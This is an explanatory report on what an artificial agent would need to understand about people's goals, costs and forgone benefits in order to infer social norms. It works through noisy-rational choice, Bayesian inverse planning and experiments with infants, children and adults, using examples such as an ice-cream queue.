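# What an artificial agent must understand about people to learn norms from the consequences of their actions

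## What is a norm, and what can consequences reveal about it?

Social norms are a group's informal rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, for whom, and in which situations. Some coincide with laws, such as which side of the road to drive on, but many appear in no law, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), anyone who enters a community has to notice that a rule governs some behaviour, then infer what the rule is, whom it binds and what happens to people who break it. Children do much of this without being deliberately taught.

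A robot working in a nursing home has the same problem. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) tried to set out what such a robot would have to represent and learn. Part of their argument concerns how an action burdens the person who takes it and what it does for everyone else. People use this evidence all the time, but the algorithms of 2019 could not.

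### A rule that people follow and demand of each other

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, some action in some context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough demand that others follow it. The norm's prevalence is the share of members who follow it, and its normative demand is how strongly members demand this of each other.

A common behaviour is a norm only if people expect it of each other. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anybody. Collective habits are not norms either, for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would do whatever their neighbours did. Values such as fairness or dignity are broader than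 norms, since they bear on many kinds of action across many contexts, while a norm is an instruction for a particular kind of action in a particular context.

Under this definition, a person complies with a norm only if she knows that both conditions hold and acts because of them. Someone who stands behind other people because the corridor is too narrow to pass them isn't complying with a norm, but to an onlooker she looks the same as someone who is.

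A norm that requires an action is a prescription, and one that forbids an action is a prohibition. Both vary in strength. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle asked English speakers to imagine someone teaching them the norms of a new community, and to rate from 1 to 11 how strongly the community wanted or opposed a behaviour, given the word the teacher used. "Suggested" averaged 5.4, "expected" 8.9 and "required" 10.3. For prohibitions, the ratings ranged from about 4 for "frowned upon" to 10.6 for "forbidden". These findings are about words in one language, but different sets of words kept producing the same four or five levels, so the levels are less likely to reflect vocabulary alone.

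Prevalence and demand usually rise together, but not always. When a community's norms are changing, people sometimes keep demanding behavior that fewer and fewer of them practice. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that people barely insist on, because following it benefits them anyway. A learner that judged such a norm by counting its followers would think it much stronger than it is.

Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors gave a different definition in 2013, on which a norm exists when enough people judge that one ought to do something and enough people know that the others judge so, even if nobody does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms describes a case that seems to support this view. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer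 would rarely have seen anyone share, yet the norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone. The 2019 definition fits this case less well, because it is hard to say whether people who arrange never to owe anyone a share are following the norm.

Researchers disagree more sharply about sanctions, the reactions that reward or punish people for keeping or breaking a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which a newcomer must work out the hidden norm of a simulated community, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can observe. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out because, they argue, a community could have a norm it has never needed to enforce. If sanctions are part of what a norm is, seeing someone punished is close to direct evidence of the norm. If a norm consists of conformity and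 mutual demand, the demand can only be inferred from signs such as a scolding or, perhaps, a person quietly putting up with an inconvenience.

### Four kinds of evidence

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for norms into four kinds: instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

Instruction is the most direct way to learn a norm. A sign or spoken rule can even convey prevalence ("everybody here is making a donation") and demand ("suggested" or "required"). But instruction is scarce. Communities publicly display very few of their laws, and people may state norms aloud even more rarely. When they do, they leave most of the context unsaid, so the learner has to work out when the rule applies and what would satisfy it.

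Watching what people do supplies far more material. A newcomer to a cafeteria looks around to see whether customers clear their own dishes, and children infer norms from other people's behaviour from the age of two or three. But when people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to watch. An observer in a quiet library doesn't see each person refraining from shouting. Prohibitions may be hard to bring to mind even for the people who hold them. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of everyday scenes and had them type the norms that applied there. People typed an average of 6.4 prescriptions per scene but only 5.0 prohibitions. Of the most common prescriptions, 87.5% were specific to one scene, compared with 48.8% of the most common prohibitions. To explain this, the researchers propose that a prohibition comes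 to mind mainly when someone considers doing the forbidden thing.

The other weakness of behaviour patterns is that many people also do things simply because they want to. In a follow-up to the same study, asking what people would *want* to do in a scene drew clearly different answers from asking what they should do, but an onlooker can't see which of the two explains a person's behaviour. A learner that copies whatever is common will pick up pointless habits along with the norms, and current language models do this. *Reading the Room* (2026) placed language-model agents among others who had idiosyncratic habits as well as a real norm. When the researchers added a penalty for copying the habits, the agents got worse at both following the norm and doing their task, rather than becoming more selective about what they copied. The strongest model lost more than half its performance on both.

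Disapproval is better at separating norms from habits. If people chide a man for cutting in line, both he and the bystanders learn that he broke a rule, and the force of the reaction gives them some idea of how strong the rule is. But disapproval requires a violation, and there may be few in a community where nearly everyone complies. NormGym dealt with a similar problem by having at least one simulated resident break the norm in every learning session, so that the newcomer would see something informative. Approval is scarcer, because people praise those who exceed a norm but seldom those who merely meet it, for example by standing in line or not cheating on a test.

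There is therefore a large gap in the evidence when people simply comply and nobody explains the rule, breaks it or reacts. Consequences help fill this gap. Malle and colleagues give the example of a warm day at the beach, where many people are eating ice cream and many are queueing at the ice-cream stand. Counting people doesn't distinguish the two activities, yet only queueing is a norm. The form of the behaviour offers a hint, since people queue in much the same orderly way but eat ice cream in all sorts of ways. But uniformity is weak evidence of a norm, because people also walk upright with great uniformity, and they do so only because that is how human bodies work most comfortably.

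The better clue is that people wait in line even though everyone would rather order on arrival. Each person's taste for ice cream explains why she eats it, but not why she forgoes the benefit of ordering right away. Actions that benefit other people, like tipping or holding a door, are also some evidence of a norm. A rare action that visibly harms someone, such as taking another person's ice cream, suggests that the person who did it has broken a prohibition.

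Observable consequences are also incomplete evidence. A forgone benefit is the difference between what happened and something that did not happen, and an observer can see only what happened. To make sense of the line at the stand, an observer must suppose that the people in it want ice cream soon, that waiting is a burden to them, that pushing in would burden the others, and that they could have walked straight up to the counter. Malle and colleagues concluded that an artificial agent "would have to" have the corresponding capacities: to infer a person's goals, to assess costs and benefits for that person and for others, and to compare what the person did with what she could have done instead. They also wrote that no algorithm could yet exploit this evidence, but that was in 2019 and may no longer be true. The claim about capacities is stronger because it concerns what any agent would need,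 however it was built. The rest of this report examines whether that claim is true.

### The mathematics

Testing the claim takes four ideas from decision theory and probability, none of them difficult.

*Utility* is a number that represents how good a particular person considers an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, we use expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a commuter's bus is on time three days in four. Taking it is worth 3 to her when it is on time and −1 when it isn't, so its expected utility is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2. If walking is worth 1, she gives up 1 unit of expected utility when she walks.

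People do not always take the best option, and the usual way to allow for this is *noisy-rational choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the expected utility of c and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite β she always chooses the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). For the commuter, β = 1 gives a 73% chance of taking the bus, and β = 3 gives 95%.

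Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential from two assumptions about choices among three or more options: people choose better options more often, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two options depends only on the difference in their utility. The ratio of the first option to the second, times the ratio of the second to the third, must equal the ratio of the first to the third. So when utility differences add, the ratios must multiply, and only an exponential function has this property. The second assumption fails when options are near-duplicates. If the commuter gets a second bus that differs from the first only in colour, the formula with β = 1 lowers her chance of walking from 27% to 16%, although nothing she cares about has changed. An observer who uses this model has to be careful about what counts as a separate option.

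Two objections go deeper. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that human errors are not just noise. People settle for good enough and weigh losses more heavily than gains, in ways that a single β cannot capture. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, would drop utility from the explanation of norms altogether. On their theory, people act by completing patterns, in effect asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and the utilities modellers write down are guesses on which too much depends. They do accept that incentives affect behaviour, which probably leaves room for an observer to use utility as a rough way to describe what people do, even if nothing in the head of the person in line corresponds to it.

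*Bayes' rule* gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Written in odds (the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false), the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American mortality figures. A randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year, which is odds of about 0.0088. People aged 75 or older made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who did not, so learning that the person was in this age group gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.089, or a probability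 of 8.2%.

The same arithmetic applies to norms. A visitor to an unfamiliar house thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the household expects guests to take off their shoes. She then sees a guest do it. If nine in ten guests would take off their shoes under such a norm and three in ten would do so without one, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to 43%. Seeing a second guest do the same raises it to 69% if that guest decided independently, but much less if the guest was copying the first. If the path is muddy from rain, however, nine in ten guests might take off their shoes with or without a norm. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the visitor learns nothing about the household's rules from seeing guests take off their shoes, no matter how many do.

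## How can an observer infer what a person is trying to achieve?

The visitor who watched guests take off their shoes needed to know how often guests would do so under a norm and how often they would do so without one. When the question is what a person wants, an observer can get the corresponding numbers from a model of how people choose. If the observer can predict what a woman would do if she wanted coffee, and what she would do if she wanted a newspaper, then her actual behaviour is evidence about which of the two she wants. Cognitive scientists call this inference *inverse planning* because it reverses the process of starting with a goal and working out what to do.

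### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a procedure. The observer lists the goals the person might have and gives each one a prior probability. For each goal, the observer works out how someone with that goal would probably act in this situation, using noisy-rational choice so that a detour is unlikely but not impossible. Bayes' rule then combines the two:

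probability of the goal, given the actions ∝ probability of the actions, given the goal × prior probability of the goal

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer does the multiplication for every goal on the list, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The observer can also use these probabilities to predict what the person will do next.

To see whether people reason this way, Baker and his co-authors showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The volunteers learned that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

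Two of the mazes were identical except that the wall in the middle was solid in one and had a gap in the other. When the alien walked around the solid wall, people thought it about equally likely to be heading for A or B, because the way around was essentially the shortest path to both. When it walked around the wall with the gap, they thought B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have cut through. The alien took the same steps in both mazes, so the volunteers must have been taking account of the path it could have taken and didn't. (How an observer knows which paths were open is a separate problem.)

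The inference also depends on which explanations the observer considers, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among those, and no amount of evidence can lead the observer to any other. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer who assumes that she has one fixed destination can only conclude that she is erratic, which in the model means a low β. An observer who allows for changes of goal can conclude that she changed her mind, and one who allows for errands along the way can conclude that she has just posted a letter. In the maze experiment, the model that allowed goals to change matched people's ratings best.

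### Reward and cost

Unlike the alien in the mazes, people also choose which goals to pursue, and they drop goals that are too much trouble. *The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that from early childhood, people understand each other as weighing rewards against costs. In the simplest version, the utility of a plan is the reward of the outcome minus the total cost of the actions needed to reach it. People expect others to choose plans with high utility, allowing for some noise, and infer the rewards and costs from the choice.

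The theory is "naïve" in that it describes how ordinary people explain behaviour, whether or not people really decide that way. Jara-Ettinger and his co-authors compare it to intuitive physics, which is wrong in many details but good enough for catching a ball. But where the intuitive theory is consistently wrong in one direction, the observer's conclusions will be too.

Suppose a woman can eat at a nearby restaurant, at a cost of 1, or at one across town, at a cost of 4. They serve different foods. The food she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4, but the observer doesn't know which she prefers and starts out thinking that both are equally likely. With β = 0.5, noisy-rational choice gives these predictions:

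| If she prefers | Utility of far place | Utility of near place | Chance she goes far | Chance she stays near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the far food | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| the near food | 4 − 4 = 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1.1% | 98.9% |

If she crosses town, the likelihood ratio in favour of the far food is 81.8 / 1.1, or about 74, and the probability that she prefers it rises from 0.5 to about 0.99. If she eats nearby, the likelihood ratio in favour of the near food is 98.9 / 18.2, or about 5.4, and the probability that she prefers it rises only to about 0.84. Crossing town is stronger evidence because someone who prefers the near food has almost no reason to do it, whereas someone who prefers the far food will still eat nearby almost one time in five to save herself the trip.

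A longer trip makes the difference larger. If crossing town carried a penalty of 8, the probability that a person who went there preferred the far food would still be above 0.99, but the probability that a person who ate nearby preferred the near food would be only 0.62, because most people who prefer the far food would also stay near home.

More generally, putting great effort into pursuing something shows that a person values it highly, while pursuing it with little effort reveals little about how much they value it. A refusal is more informative when the effort required is small. Someone who won't cross the room for a thing probably doesn't want it, but someone who won't cross a continent for it may still want it a good deal.

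These conclusions also depend on how careful the observer thinks the woman is. With β = 0.1, the original trip across town raises the probability for the far food only to 0.67, because she might well have gone there by mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people also have false beliefs, plan badly and choose inconsistently over time, and an observer can't tell such errors from unusual tastes by behaviour alone.

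False beliefs matter even in this simple case. If the woman has never heard of the nearby restaurant, her trip across town is almost no evidence of which food she prefers. This problem didn't arise in the maze model because the alien was assumed to see the whole maze. In life, an observer has to consider the costs and rewards that the person expected, and even young children seem to understand this. Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues describe an experiment in which four-year-olds watched two puppets choose the same unfamiliar fruit. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children correctly identified it as the one that had never seen the fruits before.

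Other experiments tested whether children understand the trade-off between what someone wants and how hard it is to get. Five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, then cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each snack once, but the children concluded that it preferred crackers. They could also use a puppet's known preferences to infer how hard an action was for it. Two puppets, one that preferred crackers and one that liked both snacks equally, each took cookies from a low box instead of crackers from a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

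### Infants

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with 80 infants. At that age, infants can't yet walk or jump, and they have had almost none of the conversation about what people want and why that children of four or five have had for years.

In the first experiment, 24 infants watched an animated character respond to two others, the targets. For one target, the character jumped over a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. For the other, it jumped over the medium barrier but turned back at a tall one. It reached both targets equally often and gave up on both equally often, so only the effort differed. Then the barriers disappeared, and the character, now the same distance from both targets, went to one of them.

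Infants usually look longer at events that surprise them, so if they had worked out which target the character valued more, they should have looked longer when it chose the other. They looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the target for which it had made only the low jump, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the target for which it had jumped higher.

Higher jumps are also longer and faster, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. The second experiment, with another 24 infants, controlled for both by replacing the barriers with ramps of different steepness. The infants again looked longer at the choice of the less valued target, 30.9 seconds against 27.1. The third, with 32 infants, used gaps of different widths, so that greater effort no longer meant climbing higher. The average looking times were 23.1 and 17.5 seconds. Across all three experiments,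 the difference in looking time was about 0.42 standard deviations.

The first experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had not predicted whether surprise would lead to longer or shorter looking. They predicted the direction in advance for the other two, and both results matched. Effort took a different form in each experiment, so no single visible feature of the movement explains all three results. Liu and colleagues also compared several computational models, and only one that combined abstract costs with abstract rewards accounted for both these findings and earlier ones.

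But they varied only physical effort, and they say they don't know whether infants treat mental effort or risk in the same way. A queue mainly takes people's time. The experiments deliberately kept the duration of the jumps constant, so they don't show whether an infant would see a long wait as a sign that someone badly wants ice cream.

### Ranking other people's choices

Adults can make much finer comparisons. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave each of 85 students 47 cards, each recording somebody's choice. For 43 students, the options were bags of candy, and the chosen bag always contained candy X. These students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For the other 42, the options were sets of electric shocks, and they judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

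Choosing candy X by itself over four other single candies was the strongest evidence that a person liked X. Choosing a bag of four candies that included X over a single different candy was weak evidence, since almost anyone would do that. The evidence was weakest when the person had only one bag to choose from.

The researchers predicted the order with an inverse model much like the one in the restaurant example, without adjusting it to fit the students' answers. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candy and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A second model, which used only the probability of the choice if the person liked X best, did very badly, with a correlation of −0.51 for candy. Someone who likes X best will certainly take the only bag on offer, but because everyone else would too, the choice doesn't reveal a preference, as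 in the muddy path example.

The students may have used a checklist of surface features, such as how many candies the person took or passed up, instead of reasoning about choice. Jern and his co-authors drew up ten such features and fitted their weights to the students' rankings. For candy, all ten features together did worse than the inverse model. For shocks, two features were enough to beat it, and a single feature gave a better account of 21 of the 39 students whose answers the researchers analysed. The checklist did worse on choices not used in the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.90 for the inverse model. Still, many people seem to take shortcuts when every option is unpleasant. That may matter for norms, since complying with one often means putting up with something unpleasant.

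Rules of thumb also fail to settle the answer when they conflict. One question in a second experiment, run online with 160 people, compared two choosers. The first took a bag containing X and one other candy, and passed up two bags of two candies each. The second took X alone and passed up two single candies. Passing up more candy, as the first did, suggests a stronger liking for X, but so does taking nothing except X, as the second did. The psychologist Darren Newtson published a similar comparison in 1974, but his principles did not determine which consideration should count for more. The inverse model predicts a slightly stronger liking for X in the person who took it alone, and participants on average judged the same.

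A third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If they did, they would learn nothing new from seeing someone make the same choice again. The 30 participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, as noisy-rational choice predicts. So the noise in the model reflects how people expect others to choose, at least for choices among candies. Jern and colleagues doubt that people would expect the same noise in a choice between $10 and $20.

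### When people do things they don't want to do

In all these experiments, the person acts on her own desires. Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025) observe in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences* that earlier research had studied desire in isolation, although people often do things because it is their job. When someone does a task that is part of her job, an observer can attribute it to her liking the task, to the job, or to a mix of the two.

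In one experiment, 50 people saw the choices of a freelancer who picked one of two tasks each hour and was paid for two of the four possible tasks. They rated how much he liked each task and how much he cared about the job. An inverse model that added an extra reward for doing paid work predicted these ratings well, with a correlation of 0.87. But counting how often the freelancer chose each task did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.92. In a second experiment, which used choices for which the two methods made different predictions, the correlation was 0.95 for counting and only 0.16 for the inverse model.

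Counting alone does not explain why, among tasks with the same count, people tended to think that the freelancer liked the paid ones less than the unpaid ones. The inverse model predicted this difference. People seem to have made a quick count and then adjusted it for the job, which they could do because the experimenters had told them which tasks were paid.

Someone learning a community's norms doesn't have this information. In 2016, Jara-Ettinger and his co-authors set aside cases involving cultural norms and said it was unclear how anyone could assign a cost to breaking a norm without knowing what the norm is. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) go further and argue that people have a second intuitive theory, separate from their understanding of minds, which explains behaviour through roles and the rules attached to them.

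The queue at the ice-cream stand shows what goes wrong without such an addition. Suppose an observer's model contains only people's goals and the physical effort and time needed to reach them. A woman could walk straight up to the counter, but she waits in line. She gets the same ice cream either way, so the observer can explain the wait only by how she feels about waiting. If waiting lowers her utility by 3 units, then with β = 0.5 the model predicts that she will join the line only 18% of the time. If she enjoys waiting and gains 3 units, it predicts 82%. After seeing her wait on five visits, even an observer who initially believed that only one person in a hundred enjoys queueing will be about 95% sure that she does.

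Under the naïve utility calculus, people normally assume that actions are burdensome and outcomes rewarding, but when that fails to explain what someone does, they can suppose that the person finds the action itself rewarding. This is often right, for example about a man who runs ten kilometres and ends up where he started. But a woman who enjoyed queueing would join the longer of two lines. If she joins the shorter one, the observer has to reject that explanation, and the only one left on the list is that she keeps making the same mistake.

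## Why does a forgone benefit count as evidence of a norm?

The observer at the ice-cream stand can make sense of the queue by considering a norm as one possible explanation. As with the guests' shoes, the observer then compares how likely people would be to wait if the norm existed and if it didn't.

### The queue in numbers

Suppose that walking straight up to the counter is worth 10 to each customer, and that waiting in line for the same ice cream is worth 6, because waiting takes time. If there is a norm of queueing, breaking it costs a customer 8, which reduces the value of walking up to the counter to 2. The 8 stands for whatever makes people comply, such as fear of a scolding or a feeling that pushing in is wrong. With β = 0.5, noisy-rational choice gives the probability that a customer waits:

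without a norm: exp(0.5 × 6) / [exp(0.5 × 6) + exp(0.5 × 10)] = 0.12

with a norm: exp(0.5 × 6) / [exp(0.5 × 6) + exp(0.5 × 2)] = 0.88

The likelihood ratio is about 7.4. If the observer initially gives a norm a probability of 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4. Seeing one person wait multiplies the odds by 7.4, which raises the probability to about 0.65. A second person raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.99, if each decided independently. A customer who walks straight to the counter is equally strong evidence against a norm, so after three people wait and one doesn't, the probability is 0.93.

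Suppose the observer sees people eating ice cream and wonders whether a norm requires it. Eating is worth 4 more than not eating, so 88% of people would eat without any norm. A norm with the same penalty of 8 would raise this to 99.8%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.13, so seeing one person eat raises the probability of the norm from 0.20 to 0.22. Seeing many people eat would eventually provide strong evidence, but seeing one person decline offsets the evidence from about 31 people eating. On a beach with no such norm, about one person in eight would decline, so the observer would soon drop the idea.

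A norm gives people an extra reason to do something. If they already have reason enough, the extra one hardly changes their behaviour, and their behaviour therefore says hardly anything about whether it exists. If they have good reason to do something else, the extra one can decide the matter. For a choice between two options, where g is the forgone benefit and c is the cost of breaking the norm, the general formula is:

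likelihood ratio = [1 + exp(βg)] / [1 + exp(β(g − c))]

The table uses c = 8, β = 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.2. The forgone benefit is negative when the person did what she would have preferred anyway.

| Forgone benefit | Chance of the action without a norm | Chance with a norm | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a norm after one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (eating ice cream) | 88% | 99.8% | 1.1 | 0.22 |
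| 0 | 50% | 98% | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 4 (waiting in line) | 12% | 88% | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.8% | 50% | 28 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.2% | 12% | 48 | 0.92 |

The evidence gets stronger as the forgone benefit grows, but it also gets rarer. When people would give up 12 by complying and only 8 by breaking the norm, most of them break it, so the observer seldom sees anyone comply. However much a person gives up, a single observation can't multiply the odds by more than exp(βc), which is about 55 here.

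This inference depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. If β is 0.1, seeing one person in line raises the probability of a norm only to 0.27, since she may well have joined by accident. If β is 1, seeing her there raises it to 0.93.

How strongly an act suggests a norm can also depend on who does it. A dinner guest who eats what the host serves reveals almost nothing about manners if he is hungry, but a good deal if he has just had a full meal elsewhere. So when most people want to do what a norm requires, an observer can still learn the norm from the few who don't want to but do it anyway, if she can tell who they are.

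### How strong, how general, and what kind of norm

The observer had to assume that the penalty for breaking the norm is 8, but she can also treat that number as uncertain. If the penalty were only 2, just 27% of customers would wait, compared with 88% at a penalty of 8. Three people waiting therefore favour the stronger norm over the weaker one by about 35 to 1. This inference corrects the error of judging a norm's strength by counting the people who follow it. If nearly everyone complies at a substantial loss, something must be making up for that loss.

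One woman might still be waiting because she likes queueing. Suppose one customer in ten prefers waiting, by the same margin of 4 by which the others prefer the counter. Seeing her in line now raises the probability of a norm only to 0.53, and the probability that she likes queueing rises from 0.10 to 0.27. If two more people join the line, the probability of a norm rises to 0.96, and the probability that she likes queueing falls to 0.13, although she has done nothing new. The newcomers' behaviour is evidence about her because they would share a norm with her, but there's no reason to expect them to share an unusual taste.

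Seeing the same woman wait three times is much less useful. It raises the probability of the norm only to 0.72, because one unusual taste would explain all three visits. The observer needs to see different people each pass something up. Even this helps rule out only explanations that vary from person to person, and some explanations, such as a locked counter, apply to everybody.

Malle and colleagues treat forgone benefits as a sign of prescriptions. But with only two options, we cannot tell a rule that people must wait from a rule that they must not go ahead of others, since both make the counter less attractive by the same amount. We can tell them apart if there is a third option. Suppose a customer can also leave without ice cream, an option worth 4. If everyone who arrived had to wait, leaving would break the rule, and fewer than 1% would leave. If the rule only forbade going ahead of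 others, about 24% would leave. Seeing one person look at the line and leave therefore favours the prohibition by about 40 to 1.

Forgone benefits are useful evidence because obeying a prohibition usually leaves nothing to observe, as in the quiet library. But suppose a reader's phone rings and she hurries out to the lobby before answering. An observer who realises that she wanted to take the call and could have taken it at her desk has seen someone obey a prohibition.

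### Do people make this inference?

The calculation shows what an observer should conclude from certain assumptions. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, investigated whether ordinary people reason similarly. They proposed that people think of a norm as a constraint that everyone in a setting shares, and of desires as belonging to individuals.

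They built small causal models of a situation with two people. An actor can follow or break a norm that may or may not exist, and a judge who sees the actor break it can object or say nothing. Each of them may or may not want the action in question. Three models differ in how the norm influences behaviour:

- In the *joint-effect* model, norms and desires both influence what people do, but a norm doesn't change what anyone wants. Tan and Ong compare this to Kant's distinction between duty and desire. The queue calculation has this form, because customers dislike waiting equally with or without the norm.
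- In the *desire-mediation* model, a norm can influence people only by changing what they want. This resembles Hume's view that only desires move people to act.
- In the *fully connected* model, a norm does both. It changes what people want, and it also influences their actions directly.

For comparison, Tan and Ong also tested a model with desires but no norms and another with norms but no desires.

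In the experiment, 200 Americans recruited online each read two stories, one involving a possible prescription and the other a possible prohibition. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a tray-return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, sees this and can ask Bailey to return it. In the second, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper on a city street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

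For each story, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five sets of questions. Answers to four of the sets supplied the models' assumptions, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey didn't want to. About 50 people per story answered the fifth set, which asked how likely it was, given what Bailey and Casey did, that there was a norm and that each of them wanted the tray returned. The models therefore predicted one group's conclusions from other groups' assumptions. The correlations between the predictions and the average answers were as follows.

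| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

People also combined evidence from the two characters, as the models predicted. They thought a norm was less likely when Bailey left the tray, and more likely again when Casey then objected.

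Participants' own assumptions about the tray contradicted both of the simpler models. They thought that Bailey and Casey would be more likely to want the tray returned if there were a norm, which the joint-effect model rules out. They also thought that a norm would make Bailey more likely to return the tray whether or not Bailey wanted to, which the desire-mediation model rules out. Only the fully connected model allows both assumptions, yet it predicted people's conclusions less well than either simpler model and no better than the model without norms.

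Tan and Ong suggest that the averages could not show which model was right because participants varied so much in their ratings, and perhaps in their whole way of thinking about norms. The littering story gave a clearer result. Under the desire-mediation model, Avery's littering mainly shows that Avery wanted to litter, so the probability of a norm falls less than it did in participants' ratings. The fully connected model predicted the larger drop.

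The fully connected model had an average correlation of 0.939 across the two stories, and the joint-effect model had 0.931. The difference is tiny, so the evidence against the joint-effect model comes mostly from what participants assumed about desires. If those assumptions were right, the queue calculation is too simple. People who grow up with queueing may come to want to wait their turn, and an observer who considered only what they wanted would conclude that they give up very little by waiting.

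Tan and Ong also warn that many participants were sure of the norm before they had seen anyone act. This makes it hard to detect a rise in belief after someone complies and easy to detect a fall after someone doesn't. In the queue example, an observer whose belief in the norm starts at 0.9 raises it only to 0.985 on seeing a person wait, but lowers it to 0.55 on seeing a person go straight to the counter. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no idea what the norms are.

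The experiment is also limited as a test of the claim about consequences, because the effort needed to comply never varied; Bailey's walk to the tray station was always the same length. The results are good evidence that people explain behaviour by norms and desires together and that they combine evidence from different people, but they don't show whether a longer walk would have made a norm seem more likely.

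### Inferring norms from how common a behaviour is

Tan and Ong set aside how people infer what others approve of from how common a behaviour is. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies of this question with 2,671 people. The researchers described a behaviour, asked participants how much other people approved of it, then told them that either 20% or 80% of people did it and asked again. Participants who heard 80% raised their estimates of approval, and those who heard 20% lowered theirs by a smaller amount.

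The estimates moved more for matters of fairness and convention than for personal preferences. The ice-cream calculation would lead us to expect this, since the popularity of something people like doing is poor evidence that they demand it of each other. But the estimates also moved less for harmful behaviour, which the calculation doesn't explain as easily. Deutchman and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people hold to rules against harm whatever others do. Another possible reason is that participants already had firm opinions about harm, because all the behaviours were familiar.

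They also cite a 2018 finding by Lindström and colleagues that people judge even selfish acts to be more moral when the acts are common. The calculation gives a similar result, so the finding can fit the idea that observers pay attention to forgone benefits, even though a selfish person forgoes nothing. One customer who goes straight to the counter lowers the probability of a queueing norm from 0.20 to 0.03, and if no norm forbids what he did, it was less bad than it looked. But a much cruder rule, that whatever is common is good, would produce the same judgments without any reasoning about what people want.

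An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling all participants the same thing about how common a behaviour is and varying only how much people give up to do it. In *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues planned a similar study, a survey of 200 people in Italy starting in September 2025, to measure whether guilt and monetary cost affect what people infer about norms. However, their prediction about money concerns the opposite inference, in which people hear that others approve of an expensive behaviour and estimate how many do it.

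### Costly displays

Malle and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Joseph Henrich, a researcher in human evolution, for the link between personal sacrifice and norms. Henrich was addressing a different question, which was how people decide whether to believe what others tell them when speakers can easily be insincere. He proposed that people look for *credibility-enhancing displays*, actions that would make little sense unless the speaker believed what he was saying. *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?* (Singh and Henrich, 2020) gives the example of a man who says that a mushroom is safe. If he then takes a bite of it himself, a doubtful listener has a good reason to believe him.

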